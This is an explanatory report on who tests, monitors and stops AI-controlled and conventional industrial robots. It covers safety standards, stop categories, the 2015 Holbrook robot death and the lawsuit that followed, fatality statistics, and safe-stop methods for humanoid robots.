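# Who tests, monitors and stops AI-controlled robots in workplaces and critical infrastructure

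## The three jobs, the parties and the ways a machine can stop

An AI-controlled robot is a machine that acts on the physical world and takes at least some of its commands from learned software, which engineers train on examples instead of writing rule by rule. Such robots pick parts in warehouses, haul ore and carry passengers, and similar software adjusts cooling equipment and chemical processes. Someone has to test such a machine for safety before it is used, monitor it while it runs, and be able to stop it. The same is true of ordinary industrial robots, and most of the terms below come from that field because engineers there have had decades to settle who does what.

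Most robots in use are still of the older kind. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counted 5 million industrial robots in operation worldwide in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, and more than 600,000 new installations. It defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable manipulator with three or more axes, however it was programmed, so the total does not show how many run on learned software. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes most robots in use as single-purpose units for repetitive work such as spray-painting cars. There are far fewer humanoids, which are shaped roughly like a person. About 2,500 shipped in 2024, and the same paper cites a projection of around 82,000 for 2026. Some shipped humanoids may go to laboratories or showrooms, so these figures do not show how many are at work.

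### Who stands around a robot arm

Testing means finding out how a machine behaves in the conditions it will meet, both before people rely on it and after anyone changes it. Monitoring means observing the machine in use closely enough to notice a fault, a near miss or a slow drift away from the tested conditions. Stopping means bringing the machine into a condition where it does no further harm, which requires both the ability and the authority to do so. A party can hold one of these jobs without the others. For example, the firm that trained a model may have tested it for months without ever seeing the factory where it runs, while a worker near the machine has a stop button but no access to the test results.

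An imaginary robot arm in a pump factory lifts metal castings out of a bin and sets them in a lathe. A learned model uses images from a camera above the bin to compute where the gripper should close and what path the arm should follow. Every twenty minutes a worker walks up with a fresh bin, and a laser scanner at floor level detects anyone who comes close.

The developer trained the model, and the manufacturer built the arm and sold it under its own name. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1*, the 2025 edition of the international standard for industrial robots, treats the arm as an incomplete machine because the hazards vary with the use. For the same reason, ISO no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". Engineers can verify that a particular application is fit for sharing space with people, but they can't verify this for a bare arm. A third firm, the integrator, completes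 the machine by fitting the gripper, camera, scanner and fences and making them work together on site. Part 2 of the standard covers that work. The pump factory is the deployer, which employs the workers and runs the arm from day to day.

In its manual for inspectors, *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) divides the testing between the integrator and the employer. The integrator should run acceptance tests at the site, with the site's own power supply and neighbouring machines, and the employer should verify them before the first start-up. From then on, the employer has to keep the installation in the condition that passed, which means remeasuring how quickly the arm stops, rechecking the safety distances, and comparing checksums, short numbers computed from the safety settings, to see whether anyone has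 altered a setting. OSHA adds that trusting the integrator is not enough. An employer that does its own integration also takes on the integrator's duties.

The manual is guidance based on the 2012 American robot standard, which has since been revised, and it has only a few sentences on artificial intelligence. Its checks would show that the scanner still works, but not whether the model has begun to choose worse grips since a new batch of castings arrived. The developer could check the model's choices only if the factory sends it data, and otherwise it may be that nobody checks them.

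The remaining parties are two kinds of outside body. A notified body is an organisation that an EU state has authorised to check products against legal requirements. A regulator enforces the rules and, in some industries, decides whether a machine may run. ISO says its standard is relevant to manufacturers, integrators and health and safety bodies, and that the resulting level of safety also affects employers, employees and maintenance firms. Neither list includes a firm that trains a model for someone else's robot. This need not leave a gap if the manufacturer or integrator is responsible for the software it installs, though testing a model is harder than taking responsibility for it.

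### Safety functions and safe states

A safety function is one whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. On the example arm, stopping when a person comes near is a safety function, but choosing a grip is not, as long as something else keeps the moving arm away from the worker.

Designers have to specify such a function in detail. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide by the German accident insurers to the main standard for safety-related machine controls, lists what the specification must contain, including the event that triggers the function, the reaction, the safe state it should reach, the time allowed for reaching it, what happens if the energy supply fails, and the conditions for a restart. For the arm, the trigger is a leg in the scanner's field and the reaction is braking. If the arm takes half a second to stop, a person walking at 1.6 metres a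 second covers 0.8 metres in that time, so the field has to begin at least that far out, plus a margin. If worn brakes stretch the stop to 0.7 seconds, the person covers 1.1 metres and the distance from the original test is too short, so the employer has to keep measuring the stopping time.

The scanner is also a separate safeguard, a simple protective system that can override the AI and does not depend on it. Its signal goes to a safety input on the arm's controller and halts the arm whatever path the model has computed. Mechanical end stops and fences with interlocked gates serve the same purpose. Manufacturers also build limits into the arm itself. The *Safety FAQ* from Universal Robots, a Danish maker of arms for use near people, lists limits on joint speed, tool force and momentum, and up to eight virtual planes that bound the workspace. The arm stops if it crosses any of these limits.

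The safe state is the condition that a machine should reach when something goes wrong. Standstill is the most common choice, but it doesn't always prevent injury. A stationary arm can still drop a casting on someone's foot if its gripper opens when the power fails, so the gripper has to stay shut without power. An arm that halts with a worker's hand between the gripper and a lathe can keep the hand trapped. The manual that ABB, a large robot manufacturer, supplies with its IRB 2600 arm describes an emergency stop that disconnects all power except the circuits for releasing the brakes by hand, so that somebody can still free the arm. For vertical loads on hydraulic or pneumatic cylinders, DGUV mentions non-return valves and extra mechanical brakes. A safe state is harder to achieve for some other machines. A humanoid falls over without power, and a chemical plant may need an automatic trip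 system to bring the process to a safe condition.

### Emergency stops, protective stops and stop categories

A person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a red button, while a sensor or safeguard triggers a protective stop automatically. Engineers sort stops into three categories by what happens to the power to the motors. A protective stop can belong to any of the three, but an emergency stop must end with that power cut, so it can only be category 0 or 1.

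| Stop category | Power to the motors | What the arm does | Main use on arms from Universal Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut at once | Every joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its path | A fault, or a breach of a safety limit |
| 1 | Cut once the arm is still | Brakes under control along its path | Emergency stop |
| 2 | Stays on | Brakes under control, then holds its position under monitoring | Protective stop, for instance from a scanner |

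A category 0 stop relies on the least equipment, since the brakes can close even if the motors don't work. However, Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains that the arm can deviate from its programmed path, which matters if a fixture or a person is beside that path. A category 1 stop avoids the deviation but needs the drives to work for another moment. The red button triggers a category 1 stop on Universal Robots' arms, while ABB sets category 0 as the default on the IRB 2600, even though its manual describes category 1 as preferred.

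In the pump factory, the scanner would normally trigger a category 2 stop, because the worker comes three times an hour and a full restart each time would reduce production. OSHA notes that the arm may then resume by itself once the sensors detect that the area is clear. Resuming automatically can be dangerous. In one accident OSHA describes, a service worker wiped the dirty reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor sent its signal, and the robot resumed its program and struck the worker.

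The emergency stop is the most visible safety device on a robot, but it is a weak one to rely on. Someone has to see the danger, decide to act and reach the button, while the arm may be moving at two metres a second. The robot manual chapter *Robot stopping functions* therefore calls the emergency stop a complementary measure that must not replace safeguards. Programmers who work within the arm's reach carry a better device, a three-position switch. The arm moves only while they hold the switch in its middle position, so it stops if they let go in surprise or clench in panic.

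### How engineers grade a safety function

Scanners, relays and brakes also fail. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the safety function unable to act when needed. The machine-control standard ISO 13849-1 sorts safety functions into five performance levels by how often dangerous failures occur on average. A parallel standard, IEC 62061, uses safety integrity levels (SIL) instead.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average interval in nonstop running | Nearest SIL |
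|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 11 years | none |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 38 years | 1 |
| c | 1 to 3 in a million | 38 to 114 years | 1 |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 114 to 1,140 years | 2 |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 3 |

Designers find the level they need by asking whether the injury would be serious, whether people are often exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. If an arm can break bones and a worker is beside it three times an hour with room to step back, the required level is d. It rises to e if a wall keeps the worker from stepping back. Universal Robots states that its safety functions reach level d, which it equates with SIL 2 in performance, though it notes that engineers derive the two grades by different methods.

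Engineers calculate such a figure from data on the parts rather than waiting 114 years to confirm it. If a single chain of sensor, logic and switch fails dangerously once in 30 years on average, its rate is 1 / (30 × 8,760 hours), or 3.8 dangerous failures per million hours, which is level b. To lower the rate, the designer adds a second chain and lets the two check each other. Protection is then lost only if the second chain fails before a check has exposed the fault in the first. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a handbook from the research institute of the German accident insurers, explains the inputs to the calculation: the layout of the chains, the reliability of the components, the share of faults that the checks catch, and precautions against a common cause that disables both chains.

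The arithmetic assumes that parts wear out or break at random, independently of one another and at a steady rate. A draft ISO technical report on these calculations tells users to check that the steady-rate assumption holds for their system. Mistakes in a specification or a program do not fit these assumptions, since a wrong line of code is wrong from the first day. Engineers call these systematic failures and assign them no rate. They try to prevent them with a written safety plan, reviews, and tests at each stage of development.

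### Why a learned model fits the grades badly

Suppose the integrator removes the scanner and relies on the camera and a learned model to recognise people. A worker in a grey coat stands in front of a grey wall, and the model outputs "no person". The camera and processor are working, and the program is running as trained. A table of component failures would not list this error, and a reviewer would not find a faulty line of code. The error will also recur whenever the same coat appears in the same light, so failures will cluster and their rate will depend on who is working the shift. Adding a second copy of the model would not help, because both copies would make the same mistake on the same image.

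The standards offer little guidance on AI. According to DGUV, the software section of the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 contains no specific requirements for software that uses AI. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in AI-controlled machines, describes the functional safety tradition as a defence against random hardware failures and systematic software faults. According to *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), models that keep learning in use are also hard to test with methods designed for machines that stay the same.

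Failures can also be counted without regard to their causes. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day. Most will be harmless, such as a crooked casting or an empty grip. If the robot runs around the clock, it makes about four mistakes an hour. It would then stay below level d's ceiling of one dangerous failure per million hours only if no more than one in four million of its mistakes were dangerous. A 99% success rate is therefore far from the scale on which engineers grade safety functions.

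The second sum estimates how long a system must run without a dangerous failure to show that it stays below that ceiling. If dangerous failures come independently at a steady rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−rn). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives r = 2.996/n, or about 3/n. At any higher rate, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n hours without a failure. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes 3 million hours. A hundred robots running day and night log 876,000 hours a year, so they would need 3.4 years. A single failure in that time would raise the bound to about 4.7/n and the time needed to 5.4 years. For the ceiling of level e, the hundred robots would need 34 years without a failure.

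A manufacturer with 10,000 identical arms would collect the 3 million hours in under a fortnight, but the hours count only if the arms run the same version of the model under similar conditions and somebody notices every dangerous error, including those that a scanner made harmless. Retraining the model puts the evidence in doubt. The formula also assumes a steady rate, which the grey coat example contradicts, so 3 million hours is if anything too few.

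The usual answer is to keep the scanner and apply the safety grade to it rather than to the model. A wrong path from the model then hurts the approaching worker only if the scanner or the stop it triggers also fails, and engineers can estimate the probability of that failure. Feng and colleagues similarly recommend combining hardware safeguards with checks that block unsafe commands while the machine runs. But a simple device can enforce limits only on what it can measure, such as distance, speed or force. Perlo and colleagues give the example of a humanoid that sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table. Every movement could be slow and gentle, so no scanner would stop it.

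### Four legal routes to use

Under self-declaration, the law lets the manufacturer or integrator assess its own product, decide whether it is safe enough and sign for the result. Universal Robots delivers its arms in Europe with a declaration that they are partly completed machinery, and the integrator is responsible for the finished installation and its CE marking, the sign of conformity with EU law. Self-declaration is quick, and the firm that did the work knows it best, but that firm also has a financial interest in the result.

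In an outside assessment, a second organisation checks the manufacturer's product. A manufacturer may pay for an assessment to reassure its customers, or the law may require one. In the EU, notified bodies carry out the legally required assessments. The certification company TÜV Rheinland has certified Universal Robots' arms and safety functions. Such a certificate covers the arm as sold, but not a gripper that an integrator adds or an AI model that a developer supplies later.

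Under prior permission, nobody may operate the machine until an authority agrees. Nuclear regulators work this way. They usually base their decision on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. The ISO standard for factory robot arms does not cover nuclear environments, underground use, potentially explosive atmospheres or anywhere the public has access.

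Enforcement after harm lets the machine run and holds somebody responsible if it injures a person. The United States largely regulates ordinary factory robots this way. OSHA does not approve them before use, but employers must keep the workplace safe, and inspectors examine the risk assessments and safeguards when they visit, which may be before or after an accident.

A single robot arm can go through several of these routes. An outside body may certify the arm, its installation may be self-declared, and an inspector may examine it after an injury. Perlo and colleagues want governments to require testing and certification for AI-controlled robots because, they argue, rules written for industrial robots suit highly autonomous machines badly. They also warn that new rules that ignore existing ones could reduce safety, and they already find the overlap between the EU's AI and machinery laws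 confusing. Under their proposal, the seller would no longer decide whether a robot passes. The proposal would not shorten the test, because an outside assessor would need the same 3 million hours to certify a learned model as a safety function from its operating record.

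## A death in a car-parts factory: how responsibility is split for ordinary industrial robots

On 7 July 2015 an industrial robot killed Wanda Holbrook, a 57-year-old maintenance technician, at the Ventra Ionia car-parts plant in Michigan. The robot ran on a conventional program, not learned software. There is a detailed public record of her death because state inspectors investigated it and her husband sued companies connected with the assembly line. The fullest account is a federal judge's opinion in that lawsuit, *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al.* (Jarbou, 2021).

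### The line and the accident

Holbrook worked on a line where robots made trailer hitches for Ford pickup trucks. The line had six enclosed zones with retractable walls between them. During production the walls stayed partly lowered so that a robot could reach over and pass a part to the next zone. A robot in zone 130 placed parts in fixtures in zone 140, robots in zone 140 welded them, and a robot in zone 150 lifted out the finished hitch to cool.

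Each zone had at least one door with an interlock, a device that prevented the zone's robots from resuming automatic operation while the door was open. To go in, a technician pressed a request button and waited for a green light. The robots in that zone stopped, and its walls rose to keep out the robots next door, which kept working. The technician then opened the door and put a tagged lock on it so that nobody could close it, a procedure called lockout/tagout.

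The parties to the lawsuit agreed on what most likely happened. A hitch lay crooked in its fixture, and the zone 150 robot failed to lift it and stalled with its arm across the lowered wall. Holbrook entered zone 150 and found the fault. To clear it, she had to stand in zone 140 and steer the arm with a teach pendant, a wired hand control. The procedure required her to leave zone 150, walk around to the door of zone 140 and request entry. Instead, she climbed over the wall, which stood only 37 inches (94 cm) above a platform on her side. Because she had not requested entry, zone 140 still had power and the wall between it and zone 130 stayed down.

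After Holbrook moved the arm away, sensors in zone 140 apparently registered an empty fixture although a hitch was still in it. A shift of four millimetres was enough to cause this error. The zone 130 robot reached in with a new part and crushed her head. The line did not react to the collision, and the robots in zone 140 then tried to weld the part. Once she had bypassed the door, only the fixture sensors held the robot back, and they were there to coordinate production, not to protect people.

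Michigan State University's *Case 404*, a summary of the state investigation, differs on one point. It reports that the zone 150 robot was still in zone 140 when the other robot entered, although the program was supposed to prevent both from being there at once. If that is correct, a programmed protection also failed.

Within hours of the death, the line had a new program that shut down all the zones involved when any door was opened. Holbrook had entered zone 150 through its door. Under the new program, opening that door would also have stopped the zone 130 robot for as long as the door stayed open, so different software would probably have saved her. The new program reduces production, since the old one let the rest of the line run during a repair.

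### Whom the family sued

Workers' compensation in Michigan pays for a death at work without proof of fault, and in return it bars most lawsuits against the employer. Ventra paid until April 2016, then stopped, saying Holbrook had been acting outside the scope of her employment. Her husband, William Holbrook, filed a complaint, and the company settled for $125,000, according to Jarbou's November 2020 opinion. In March 2017, William Holbrook sued six other defendants. The table shows the outcome for the main ones.

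| Defendant | Connection with the line | Main answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot maker | None of its robots were near the accident | Its products played no part | Dismissed, August 2019 |
| FANUC (two companies) | Supplied the robots | None recorded in the 2021 opinion | Dismissed by agreement, June 2021 |
| Flex-N-Gate | Affiliate of Ventra that ordered the line | It neither made nor sold the line | Dismissed, September 2021 |
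| Prodomax | Integrator that designed, built and programmed the line | Nobody could have foreseen the misuse | Negligence claim dismissed, product claims allowed to continue, September 2021 |

The first company dismissed from the case was a robot maker. According to *It Wasn't Me* (2019), a note on the case by the law firm Butler Snow, one of the company's engineers inspected the site, and the judge accepted a sworn statement that none of its machines were near where the accident happened.

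Prodomax was harder to defend. Michigan law protects a manufacturer from claims over misuse of its product unless the misuse was reasonably foreseeable. William Holbrook accepted that climbing the wall was misuse. Jarbou held that Prodomax had foreseen it, because its own engineering manager testified that the walls, even when lowered, were meant to stop people from crossing between zones. She did not decide whether the line was defective, noting that a chainsaw is easy to misuse in foreseeable ways but may still be as safe as it can be without ruining it as a tool.

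The negligence claim concerned the program in the line's controller, the computer that told the robots when to move. William Holbrook argued that the program should have shut down every zone from the start. Jarbou ruled that the program was itself a product, or at least part of the line's design, so only a product liability claim was possible, with capped damages. Faegre Drinker's *Software Liability* (2022), another law firm's comment, notes that courts have mostly declined to treat software as a product and that this ruling may be an outlier. If other courts followed the ruling, injured workers might be able to bring product claims directly against the developer of a robot's AI model.

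The companies also disputed who should pay Flex-N-Gate's lawyers. Flex-N-Gate's purchase terms required Prodomax to defend it against lawsuits, but Prodomax's quotation did not. In October 2021, more than eight years after the $3.5 million deal, Jarbou left a jury to decide whether the quotation was a binding offer. The purchase terms made an exception for injuries caused by someone else's alterations, which could matter a great deal for a robot whose developer keeps sending updates.

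It is unclear whether the claims against Prodomax ended in a trial or a settlement. The latest news item on Law360's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* page dates from September 2021.

### The usual division of duties

The companies at Ionia had divided the work in the usual way, as set out in ISO 10218. Under Part 1, the manufacturer designs and tests the arm and its controller, confirms that they meet the standard, and supplies the data that others need, such as stopping times. Under Part 2, the integrator assesses the risks of the complete installation, chooses safeguards and validates them, showing by measurement and trial that each one works in the finished cell. The risk assessment has to include foreseeable misuse. At Ionia, someone could have asked during that assessment whether a technician in a hurry would walk round to the next door or step over a low wall.

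The employer keeps the guards in place, trains the workers and makes sure they isolate the power before maintenance. These duties can overlap with the integrator's. Prodomax assembled the line in Ontario so that Flex-N-Gate could inspect it before shipment, and William Holbrook's lawyers found evidence that Flex-N-Gate employees took part in the early tests and the final acceptance. A customer that attends the tests may learn how the line works, but it may also come to overlook the same hazards as the integrator.

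The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 is more explicit than the previous one about which safety functions a robot needs and how reliable they must be. It also includes guidance on robots that share space with people, which ISO had published separately, and requires protection against cyberattacks that could affect safety. It does not give a method for validating a machine-learning model.

The American counterpart is R15.06, from the Association for Advancing Automation, a trade body. It dates back to 1982, and the 2012 edition brought it into line with ISO 10218 (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026, *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*). The 2025 edition adopts the new ISO text, so a manufacturer can design one arm for both markets. Both standards are voluntary in the United States unless a contract or a regulator makes them binding.

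### OSHA's role and the right to refuse work

OSHA has no rule specifically for robots. It relies on general rules for machine guarding and lockout, and on the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. To prove a breach of that clause, the agency must show that a hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause death or serious harm, and that there was a feasible way to reduce it. A voluntary standard such as R15.06 can help prove that an industry recognised a hazard.

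Michigan enforces its own equivalent rules through a state agency, MIOSHA. After Holbrook's death, it issued one serious citation because workers had entered the robot cells without using lockout. The Associated Press' *Michigan Company Fined In Employee's Death By Robot* (2016) put the proposed fine at $7,000, then the maximum for a serious violation. The World Socialist Web Site (2017), a partisan outlet, reports, citing federal OSHA records, that the fine was dropped after the company appealed. In another Michigan robot case, described by Michigan State University, inspectors used the state's general duty clause.

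The citation addressed Ventra's use of lockout, not Prodomax's choice to let the neighbouring zones run. This is partly because the law that inspectors apply places most duties on the employer, and partly because of when inspections happen. OSHA and the state agencies carry out some planned inspections, but they have far fewer inspectors than there are workplaces, so many robot cells will get their first visit only after a complaint or an injury.

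Workers have a limited legal right to refuse a dangerous task. Federal rules protect workers who refuse in good faith, if a reasonable person would see a danger of death or serious injury and there is too little time for an inspection. The worker must also have asked the employer to remove the danger, if that was possible. The Supreme Court upheld this rule in *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980). The case involved two maintenance workers who refused to step onto a mesh screen high above a factory floor, days after a colleague fell through it and died.

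The rule forbids the employer from punishing the refusal, but it does not guarantee pay for the hours not worked. A worker whose employer retaliates has 30 days to complain to OSHA, and only the Labor Department can take the case to court. The right also does little to protect workers from dangers they can't see. The Whirlpool workers knew the screen had given way, but a technician in a robot cell may have no way to know that an update has changed how quickly the robot detects people.

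### How many people robots have killed

The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research body, has looked for cases like Holbrook's across the country. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the descriptions in a national register of deaths at work for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read the matches and kept those that involved a robot. Layne found 41 deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power made contact with the victim.

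The descriptions mention maintenance in 24 of the 41 cases, or 58.5%. This is a lower bound, because some descriptions are too short to show what the victim was doing. The share rose from 42% in the first half of the period to 73% in the second, but the register also began to allow longer descriptions, so the rise may reflect better records. Where the type of maintenance was known, it was usually clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Fences do little to protect people doing this work, because they have to go inside the fence to do it.

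NIOSH announced in 2017 that its researchers had identified 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, which is more than Layne's 41 and over a shorter period. Layne's count is probably lower because it includes only confirmed cases. A keyword search alone can mislead. For example, OSHA's *Accident Search Results* list an employee who died of natural causes among the accidents filed under "robot". But Layne also thinks 41 is probably an undercount, because the search would have missed any robot that the description called something else.

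Deaths stayed between seven and nine in each five-year period from 1998, while robots became much more common. The risk per robot may therefore have fallen, but Layne's study didn't count robots or the hours people worked near them. Suresh and colleagues found that the number of robot-related compensation claims in Ohio fell by about half between 2001 and 2020. Of the 1,076 claims they identified, 85% involved only medical care or at most a week off work. Neither study has much information on learned software, and Layne notes that most of the deaths appeared to involve traditional industrial robots.

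### How an update can undo the integrator's test

When a robot works without a fence, the integrator has to show that it will stop before a person reaches it. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes a formula for the distance at which the system must detect the person:

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + allowances

Here v_h is the person's walking speed and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the time the system takes to react, T_s is the time the robot then needs to stop, and B is how far it travels while braking. The person keeps walking throughout, and the robot moves at full speed during the reaction and then slows down. The allowances cover errors in the measured positions and the distance a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor registers it.

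Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres a second towards a robot that approaches at 1 metre a second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the robot then needs 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to stop. Before allowances, the distance needed between them is 1.6 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.2, or 1.1 metres. The table compares this case with two changes that a software update could cause.

| Case | Person walks | Robot moves before braking | Braking | Distance before allowances |
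|---|---|---|---|---|
| As validated | 0.80 m | 0.10 m | 0.20 m | 1.10 m |
| Reaction takes 0.5 s | 1.44 m | 0.50 m | 0.20 m | 2.14 m |
| Robot moves at 2 m/s | 1.44 m | 0.20 m | 0.80 m | 2.44 m |

In the second case, a developer replaces the model that recognises people with a larger one. The new model may be more accurate, but it takes 0.5 seconds to produce a result. The person and the robot are approaching each other at 2.6 metres a second. If the system still reacts only when they are 1.1 metres apart, the robot hits the person 0.42 seconds later at full speed, because it has not yet started to brake.

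In the third case, the system detects people as before, but a new motion model moves the arm twice as fast. With the same braking force, the arm takes twice as long to stop and travels four times as far while braking. The developer might see the change as purely a productivity update. A speed limit in the robot's safety controller would prevent the problem if the integrator had set it to the speed used in the test.

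Neither update changes anything a worker could see, and the original validation report would still be on file. The checksums OSHA recommends would reveal a changed safety setting, but not necessarily a new model running on a separate computer. The employer therefore needs to hear about each update before it is installed, and someone has to measure the reaction and stopping times again. If the contract does not say who does this, the developer may assume the integrator will, but the integrator may have left the site years ago.

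### Whether AI should ever carry the safety function

One way to avoid this problem is to keep AI out of the safety function. The case for this is especially strong in a warehouse, where a robot can usually stop without creating a new danger and an unnecessary stop only wastes time. A laser scanner also reacts in a known time, and it can get a safety grade without the millions of hours of operation that a learned model would need.

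But simple sensors can miss people. A scanner near the floor monitors a thin horizontal slice of space, so it can detect a leg but not an arm that reaches in above it. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, an analysis of severe injuries reported to OSHA, found a need for systems that detect individual extremities. A scanner also cannot tell a person from a pallet. If it keeps stopping the robot for pallets, staff have a reason to shrink the monitored area or switch the scanner off. Layne sees a need for better sensors and for AI that recognises objects in poor light or bad weather.

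Holbrook's death gives some support to both sides. It shows that the line needed a way to detect people inside the zones, but it doesn't show that this required AI. The interlocks could register a person only at the doors. A camera with a learned model might have detected her inside zone 140, but so might a pressure mat or a scanner, and engineers could have graded the reliability of either in the ordinary way.

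A compromise is to let the model slow or stop the robot when it detects someone, but not cancel a stop from the scanner or reduce the distance that the scanner enforces. This seems better for most warehouses than a complete ban, because it uses the model's detections without depending on them. The compromise fails if the integrator later runs the robot faster or shrinks the scanner's field because the model usually detects people early. Safety would then depend partly on the model, and the integrator would have to validate it as part of the safety function.

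## Humanoid robots in factories: machines that fall when the power is cut

A laser scanner can protect a worker from a robot arm without AI by cutting the arm's power, because the arm is bolted to the floor and its brakes hold it still. A walking humanoid has no brakes that could keep it upright, so if a scanner cuts its power, it falls, possibly onto the person who set off the scanner.

A chair is statically stable because its weight stays within the area between its legs. According to *Falling Robots*, a robot needs at least three legs or two very large feet to be statically stable. A walking humanoid is dynamically stable. For much of each step its weight lies outside the area under its feet, and it stays up only because a computer keeps correcting the joints and places the next foot in time. ISO calls this "actively controlled stability" and applies the term to robots that need control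 to stay balanced and could become unstable without power.

### What each stop does to a walking robot

Suppose a humanoid weighs 70 kg, is 1.75 metres tall and walks at 1 metre a second, with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor. A simple model treats it as a weight on a stick that tips over the standing foot. To come to rest, the robot has to support itself at a point this far ahead of its centre of mass:

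d = v × √(h / g)

Here v is the walking speed, h is the height of the centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The result is 0.30 metres. If the toes reach only 0.15 metres beyond the ankle, the robot can't stop on the foot it is standing on and has to take another step. Waiting makes stopping harder because the body keeps tipping. If the centre of mass was directly above the ankle when the stop signal came, the point is 0.42 metres ahead of the ankle after a tenth of a second and 0.69 metres after a quarter of a second.

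The table applies the model to the three stop categories (power cut at once, power cut after a controlled halt, and power kept on).

| Time after the signal | Category 0 | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 s | The motors lose power and the joints go limp or lock | The robot walks on while the computer chooses a stopping motion | As category 1 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 s | A limp robot folds at the knees and is nearly down; a locked one leans at about 45 degrees | The next foot lands well ahead and takes up the forward motion | As category 1 |
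| 0.5 to 1 s | A locked robot hits the floor at about 0.7 s | The other foot comes alongside and the robot stands still | As category 1 |
| After 1 s | The robot lies on the floor | The power goes off and the robot falls, unless it first crouched, sat down or locked itself in a stable pose | The robot stands and keeps balancing |

The fall after a category 0 stop releases about 620 joules, as much as dropping a 70 kg weight from waist height. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that such a fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop.

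If a humanoid robot is still standing when a category 1 stop cuts the power, the stop has only delayed its fall. The emergency stop on Digit, a humanoid from the American company Agility Robotics, keeps the motors powered until the robot can halt without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

A category 2 stop keeps the robot on its feet. When an arm makes this kind of stop, it holds one position, and a monitor cuts the power if the arm moves. A balancing humanoid constantly makes small movements, and it may take a step if someone bumps into it. A monitor with the settings for an arm would respond by cutting the power, and the robot would fall. Category 2 also can't serve as an emergency stop.

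Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that the company's third-generation Digit robot at first had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell if communication with that controller failed. The company later put a safety controller inside the robot, which can step in if the main computer makes a bad decision, and added the category 1 stop.

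### Crouching, sitting, keeping clear or staying balanced

Engineers have proposed several ways to stop a humanoid without a hard fall. They differ mostly in how long the computer must keep working after something goes wrong.

| Method | Condition at the end | What has to stay on |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled crouch | Low stance, with a shorter fall if balance fails | Balance computer, motion sensors and leg motors for a second or two, and longer unless the joints lock |
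| Sitting down | The body rests on the floor or its own legs | The same parts for a few seconds, then nothing |
| Clear zone | People are too far away for a fall to reach them | Nothing on the robot if there is a fence, otherwise sensors that detect people |
| Powered balance | The robot stands | Computer, sensors, motors and battery until someone takes over |

Crouching is the oldest of these ideas. Renner and Behnke (2006) gave a robot a reflex that made it stop walking and lower its stance. An indicator based on the capture point, the support point in the formula above, showed whether the reflex could still restore balance or the robot needed another reaction, such as a lunge. In the example, lowering the centre of mass from 0.9 to 0.5 metres reduces the energy of a fall from about 620 to 340 joules.

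Once a robot has sat down, its power can go off, as an emergency stop requires. But sitting down takes longer and needs free floor. A worker who has tripped behind the robot would be in more danger if it sat down than if it stayed standing.

A clear zone requires the least from the software but takes up the most room. The formula for detection distance in ISO 10218 gave 1.1 metres for the arm in the earlier example. If the humanoid reacts in 0.1 seconds and then needs another second and 0.6 metres to stop, the system has to detect a person approaching at 1.6 metres a second from 1.6 × 1.1 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.6, or about 2.5 metres away. If the robot might still fall after stopping, adding its height brings the distance to 4.2 metres. The stopping distance of 0.6 metres is not extreme, since Rainbow Robotics tells users in the manual for a four-legged robot to allow up to about 1 metre on flat ground,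 and more on slopes.

Powered balance is the most demanding option for the computer, because the balance program becomes a safety function. A separate safety controller can order the robot to sit, but a working computer still has to control the legs. If the main computer has crashed, the robot needs a second one that can balance it, or it has to fall as gently as possible. Rainbow Robotics uses damping for its emergency stop. The joints stop accepting commands but still resist movement, so the robot sinks instead of dropping.

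*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) proposes using one learned model to perform the stop and others to estimate how likely it is to succeed from the robot's current position. If the estimate is too low, the robot switches to damping. This is more sensible than attempting the same manoeuvre every time, but a wrong estimate can cause the hard fall that the system is meant to prevent. The emergency stop would also depend on learned models, which are hard to grade.

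### Digit behind its barriers

Employers have so far mostly avoided the problem by keeping people away from the robots. At a car-parts factory owned by the German company Schaeffler, Agility's Digit works behind a plexiglass barrier, carrying baskets of about 11 kg from a stamping press to a conveyor belt. It can't detect people nearby. Agility says that every Digit it has deployed works behind physical barriers, because the robot's onboard safety controller and category 1 stop were not enough to guarantee the safety of people nearby.

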